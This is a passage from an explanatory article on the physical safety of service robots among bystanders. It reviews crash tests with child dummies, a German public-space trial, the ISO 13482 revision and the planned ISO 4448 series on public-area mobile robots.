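Paez-Granados and Billard extended the results by fitting a model of head impacts to their measurements. As in the earlier model for robot arms, mass had little effect above about 20 kg. For a child walking towards the robot, the risk of a skull fracture passed 5% once the robot's speed reached 1.41 m/s. Concussion became possible at a robot speed of only 0.15 m/s, because most of the relative speed came from the child's walking.

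In simulation, a rubber covering reduced the HIC by up to 93% compared with nylon. This figure is a prediction, because the EPFL tests used only nylon. Soft material works during the impact, which matters because Haddadin and colleagues found that the force peak in a hard head impact was over within 6 to 10 milliseconds, before their robot arm could react usefully.

The study used no female dummy and only one size of child dummy, and it scaled its injury probabilities for children from adult data. The 16-month-old in the Stanford accident was younger than the child this dummy represented. Paez-Granados and Billard proposed requirements that the measurements still support: lower speeds near vulnerable people and impact tests for robot coverings, similar to those for playground surfaces. They also wanted robots to recognise children and elderly people, but classifying passers-by with cameras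 or other sensors raises a privacy problem.

### Traffic rules and training

The crash tests strengthen the case for the speed limits and separate lanes suggested in the companion article. A lane that keeps a robot and a child from colliding prevents both the first impact and the child's fall, whereas a softer bumper may not prevent the fall.

Salvini and colleagues also asked for adequate training of robot users where necessary, and said they knew of no effort to teach lay users about the dangers. Training could help someone who drives a powered wheelchair or rides a Segway through a crowd, but a fully autonomous robot such as Pepper has no driver to train. To protect people around such robots, they also proposed informing the general public about the risks, although toddlers would not benefit from this.

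## 2021 to 2026: how researchers and standards bodies responded

Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, counted 46 citations of the 2021 critique as of March 2026. Other researchers therefore knew of the paper, but the count does not indicate how many accepted its argument and how many cited it only in passing. Later research on the same problem is more useful because it bears on the main claim, whether or not it was meant as a reply.

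### Later research on robots among the public

In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most dealt with physical safety. Recent work concentrated on using several kinds of sensor to avoid collisions, on parts that give way on contact, and on control systems that cope with hardware faults and falls. Fewer studies looked at cybersecurity, standards or ethics. Sárosi found that key safety standards were not being adapted as fast as the technology was developing.

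This agrees with Salvini and colleagues' general complaint but only weakly supports their specific one. Humanoids are only one kind of robot in public spaces, and a standard can be out of date in ways unrelated to bystanders. It may matter more that engineers have published many ways to prevent or soften a collision, but much less on which of them a standard should require.

*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* gives more direct evidence from a German trial, in which a panel of experts evaluated three robots between 2023 and 2025. One was a Pepper that helped visitors in a public library, and the others were cleaning robots, one in a park and one in a pedestrian underpass. After a workshop to agree on the method, the panel held two evaluations at each site, moving from controlled conditions towards public operation. It measured how well the robots did their tasks, the quality of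 their interactions with people, their safety and their economic viability. It measured interaction quality even for the cleaning robots, because they meet passers-by who aren't using them. The researchers concluded that only safety should be mandatory in such evaluations.

Few if any standards had been made for public spaces, so the baseline beyond ISO 13482 came largely from industry. It included ISO 12100 on risk assessment, ISO 13849-1 on the reliability of safety functions, ISO 3691-4 on driverless industrial trucks and IEC 63327 on cleaning robots. Specialists in occupational safety and product certification then adapted industrial test procedures to the public sites.

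Some of these procedures carry over easily to public spaces. To check whether a sensor detects people, testers place a cylinder or cone in front of it to represent a body or a limb. IEC 61496-3, which covers a class of optical protective sensors that includes laser scanners, requires test pieces in three materials. One is black and reflects 1.8% of the light, much like black corduroy trousers, one is white and reflects 80 to 90%, and one sends light straight back to the receiver. The truck standard has test pieces for a standing person and a person lying down. Clothing reflects the same share of light in a library as in a warehouse, so a robot that fails such a test is unsafe in either place.

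Passing these standards is less reassuring because, as the researchers point out, they were written for healthy working adults who have been introduced to the risks of their workplace, and they cover harm to one person at a time, not to a group. Those assumptions may not hold in an underpass. The researchers, who had to decide whether three real robots were safe enough to run, make an argument similar to the one Salvini and colleagues made about private and public spaces.

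The trial's three sites differed so much that the researchers could make few direct numerical comparisons. They concluded that a shared procedure for choosing and documenting measurements would transfer better to new cases than a fixed set of measurements. A standard for public spaces might therefore have to specify how manufacturers test for crowds or children, but let some of the figures vary by site.

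### The revision of ISO 13482

ISO began revising the standard in November 2021, according to the German standards body DIN. That was four months after the critique appeared, but the timing doesn't show that the critique led to the revision. In its proposal, ISO said that the market for service robots had been young in 2014 and that the first edition did not adequately cover the hazards specific to each type of robot. It also said that some requirements had been written with too little regard for the parts manufacturers could buy. ISO planned to base the revision partly on the experience of companies that had taken their robots through certification.

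The paper, bystanders and public spaces do not appear in these reasons, which mainly reflect the manufacturers' side of the problem. Companies learn from certification which clauses are unclear or impossible to satisfy, but little about what happens to a stranger who meets the robot two years later.

National standards bodies voted on a draft of the new ISO 13482 between 27 August and 19 November 2024, and ISO registered the final draft on 24 July 2025. In June 2026, ISO still listed it in the approval phase. By then, the testing company Intertek had already called it "EN ISO 13482:2026" in a webinar, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. A catalogue entry for the European adoption had given 22 March 2026 as its publication date while still marking it "not published", which may explain the label. The 2014 edition remains in force until ISO publishes the new one.

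The second edition would not apply to robots made before its publication, so it would not cover those already in use in shopping centres and stations. The 2024 draft that ISO circulated was still open to change, so the final wording may differ.

### What the 2024 draft would change

The clearest improvement in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) is its wider scope, which covers stationary, mobile and wearable service robots in personal and professional use. A manufacturer would no longer have to consider whether a machine contributes to anyone's quality of life. A patrol robot such as the K5 would count as a professional service robot, unless it falls under the exclusion ISO kept for "public force" robots. In the German version of the scope, ISO still refers to exercising public authority, so the standard would probably cover a private guard robot.

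Other exclusions divide up the robots that a traveller might meet in one railway station:

| Robot | Position under the 2024 draft |
|---|---|
| Information or reception robot | Covered |
| Private security robot | Covered, unless it counts as a "public force" robot |
| Commercial floor-cleaning robot | Left to IEC 63327 |
| Self-driving cargo carrier | Left to IEC 63281-2-2 |
| Robot that carries a passenger | No requirements for carrying people |

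Neither the introduction nor the scope of the draft mentions bystanders, crowds or public spaces. The introduction says that service robots need close interaction and physical contact with people, but this describes a user better than a passer-by. ISO lists four main changes, none of them about people who share a space with a robot by chance: a new structure, the removal of the clauses on person carriers, new clauses on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts, and fuller treatment of wearable robots.

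The draft refers to ISO 13855, a standard for positioning safeguards according to how fast parts of the human body approach a machine. In a footnote, ISO warns manufacturers to consider whether these speeds suit "the intended users of the robot, especially for elderly people and children". The warning is sensible, but its wording suggests that the committee had intended users in mind. It leaves out a child who runs up to a security robot, who needs the same consideration as any user.

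Judging by their titles, the hazard clauses look more promising. Separate clauses deal with collisions, instability after a collision, physical contact during interaction, mental stress, autonomous decisions and people's awareness of robots. Most of these hazards have their own subclause on verification and validation, where the committee could have included the kind of test that Salvini and colleagues wanted, but the titles don't show whether it did. The clause on collisions, for example, might require an impact test with a child dummy, or it might only require the manufacturer to keep the force acceptably low.

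The draft devotes about eight pages to robot motion and about one to awareness of robots, much as in 2014. Page counts are a crude measure, since a single sentence could require a test in a crowd, but they suggest that the committee reorganised the existing hazards more than it rethought them. Two of the annexes give examples of how to evaluate a robot's safety, covering boarding lifts and braking distance. A short braking distance protects the person in front of a robot, but it doesn't protect the people behind it in the EPFL group's example of a crowded airport.

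The ISO draft includes a term that might help with crowds, "allowed contact", defined as any contact with the robot that the manufacturer permits. A robot that gently nudges its way through a queue could fit this definition, whereas a rule against all contact would leave it unable to move. But the person being nudged has no say in what the manufacturer permits. Protection for people who never agreed to interact with the robot would depend on what the clauses on force and collisions allow, and injury data for children and elderly people were still limited when the committee drafted those clauses.

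The draft makes progress against one form of misbehaviour, taking over a robot's controls, with a clause on protection against unauthorised use and another on cybersecurity. ISO divides the cybersecurity measures into those for data privacy and those for managing access and keeping the robot's operation stable. Access controls such as passwords don't stop children from blocking or kicking a robot. The clause on instability after a collision might cover a robot that falls on someone after a shove, if the manufacturer counts a shove as a collision.

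Salvini and colleagues treated the discomfort of passers-by as a hazard, and a requirement on mental stress would not cover it if it applied only to the robot's user. A clause on awareness can help someone notice a quiet robot coming from behind, for example by requiring a sound or a light, but it is less useful to someone who has seen the robot and cannot tell which side it will pass on.

The rules for control systems could matter more to bystanders than any of the hazard clauses. Under the draft, manufacturers decide how reliable a safety function, such as a stop triggered by a sensor, must be based on the severity of the possible injury, its probability and the person's chance of avoiding it. A manufacturer that pictures an alert adult may assume that the person will step aside, and may then justify a less reliable function. A toddler, or anyone hemmed in by a crowd, may be unable to move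 away. Requiring manufacturers to assume the least able person likely to be present would protect bystanders, even if the final text did not use the word "bystander".

In the introduction, ISO also allows protective measures to differ from those in the document if a risk assessment for the particular application supports them. This flexibility is reasonable for a standard that covers everything from exoskeletons to reception robots, but it means two manufacturers can still assess the same crowded station very differently.

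### Robotic wheelchairs and road traffic

The draft is in one respect a step back for people in robotic wheelchairs and the pedestrians around them, because ISO has removed the 2014 edition's clauses on person carriers. The scope now states that the document gives no requirements for transporting people with service robots. Qolo, the standing wheelchair that the EPFL group drove into crash-test dummies, carries a person, as does the wheelchair in most of the group's airport scenarios.

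The sentence might exclude passenger-carrying robots altogether, or it might exclude only the requirements that protect the passenger, such as a secure seat. On the second reading, the standard would still cover the robot's collisions with other people. The draft covers robots with several intended uses if one of those uses falls within its scope, so the case for covering a robot that carries both luggage and passengers is stronger. A manufacturer of a robot that carries only passengers could reasonably conclude that the standard no longer helps.

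General machinery law would still apply to such a robot, or medical device law if the manufacturer sells it as a medical device. Under machinery law, the manufacturer would lose an easy route to the presumption of conformity. Annexes link the draft to the Machinery Directive and its successor, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, but they can't extend the draft's scope.

Another project of the same committee, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, was a working draft in April 2026. It is meant to set out requirements common to industrial and service robots. The draft distinguishes the two partly by whether a workplace excludes or restricts the public, and recognises that people of any age or ability may use service robots. But it excludes transporting or lifting people, so it does not fill the gap.

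The draft of ISO 13482 also gives no requirements for taking part in road traffic. This makes sense for a document about robots at walking pace, since mixing with cars needs different sensors and rules. But it is awkward for a delivery robot, which may spend most of its trip on the pavement and then cross a road. The scope does not specify whether a pavement beside a road counts as a "road traffic environment". A shopping centre clearly doesn't, so the exclusion matters little indoors.

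### Standards for one type of robot

IEC 63327, the cleaning-robot standard that the German trial used, takes a different approach by covering a single type of robot. A committee working on one type knows roughly how heavy the machine is, how fast it moves and what it does, so it can write exact requirements. ISO gave the lack of attention to robot types as a reason for revising ISO 13482, so both bodies agree that standards should take the type of robot into account.

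Setting rules by robot type has a drawback for pedestrians, because different committees may set different limits for a cleaning robot and a luggage robot of the same weight and speed, and at least one of those limits will be too strict or too loose. New types of robot also arrive before anyone has written a standard for them. Rules by type work best when added to common rules for collisions and crowds, which were still largely missing by 2026.

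### A separate series for public spaces

The EPFL repository lists the critique by Salvini and colleagues with a subtitle ending "calling for a new standard", though the abstract also allowed for an amendment. The closest match to the standard they called for is ISO 4448, a planned series on "public-area mobile robots". It comes from ISO's committee on intelligent transport systems, while the robotics committee is responsible for ISO 13482.

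ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Public-area mobile robots (PMR) — Part 1* (2024) focuses on bystanders, whom the other draft leaves out. It describes them as "inattentive, uninvolved, unprotected and untrained" in relation to what the robot is doing. It defines a public-area mobile robot by their presence, whether the robot delivers parcels, inspects pavements or patrols a mall. It covers airports, hospitals, restaurants and parks, as well as the loading of automated cars and lorries at the kerb.

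The planned parts closely match several of the EPFL group's concerns. Some would cover how robots behave on footpaths and signal to people. Others would set out what cities have to do, including checking whether a path is suitable for robots and following a procedure after a crash. Another would cover robots that carry people, which could eventually include the robotic wheelchairs that the other draft drops. The outline also includes a journey data recorder, similar in purpose to an aircraft's flight recorder.

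The resemblance does not show that the critique influenced the ISO 4448 series. Most of the series does not exist yet, so manufacturers had very little to comply with in mid-2026. Part 1 is a technical report, which gives an overview and sets no requirements. ISO began work on Part 2, about operational concepts, in October 2025 and registered a project for Part 3 on 4 May 2026.

The part most relevant to social norms is ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Public-area mobile robots (PMR) — Part 3*, a proposal for robots in places such as pavements, airports and shopping centres. It attributes jerky, unpredictable movement to robots planning only two or three seconds ahead. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers 3 to 4.5 metres in that time. If a pedestrian comes towards it at the same speed, the robot starts planning for the encounter when they are only 6 to 9 metres apart, so any correction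 has to be fairly abrupt. The proposed standard would require robots to plan further ahead, in a way that testers can measure, and to move so that people can see early where the robots are going.

A robot that only plans further ahead may find more of its routes blocked, which would worsen the freezing robot problem. The benefit of an early, gentle turn probably outweighs this risk in a sparse airport corridor, but in a dense crowd, planning further ahead would help only if the robot also predicted how people would make room for it. A good standard would have to test both situations, because a robot could do well in only one.

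How robots should signal priority is also unsettled. People decide who goes first partly through eye contact, and the World Economic Forum asks in *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* (2025) how a robot without such cues could show that it has priority. Even if cities gave robotic wheelchairs priority over delivery robots, pedestrians would need to recognise the difference, and no signal for it is yet as familiar as a siren.

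### The joint effort in the United States

A group of American and international organisations has approached the problem from the perspective of city government. A workshop on 25 September 2025 at MassRobotics, a robotics organisation in Boston, led to a joint project with the technical standards publisher ASTM International, the US standards institute NIST and the Urban Robotics Foundation. According to the World Economic Forum, the foundation's director, Bern Grush, also leads the ISO 4448 project, so the two efforts are connected.

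In its account of the workshop, MassRobotics argues that existing rules classify robots as products, vehicles or pilot projects, and that none of these categories suits machines working among people who never agreed to take part. The participants recommended registering and identifying robots, defining basic safety expectations by outcome, and varying the operating rules by place, time and crowd density. The last proposal resembles the EPFL group's suggestion to keep some robots out of very busy areas. The organisers published the recommendations in an executive summary, which cannot be used to certify robots, and invited comments for a final report.

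MassRobotics also wants the burden of adapting to fall on the robot and never on bystanders. This is an attractive design principle, particularly for children and people who cannot move aside quickly. Taken literally, it would keep robots out of dense crowds, where even human pedestrians get through only because others adapt to them. Cities could accept excluding parcel delivery robots from crowds, but would find it much harder to accept excluding someone in a robotic wheelchair.

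The proposal for reporting accidents is easier to carry out. Operators would use a standard form and include a limited amount of "black box" data, so that other companies and cities could learn from accidents as airlines do. After the accident at the Stanford Shopping Center, such a record could have helped outsiders check whether the K5's wheels were still turning when the boy fell.
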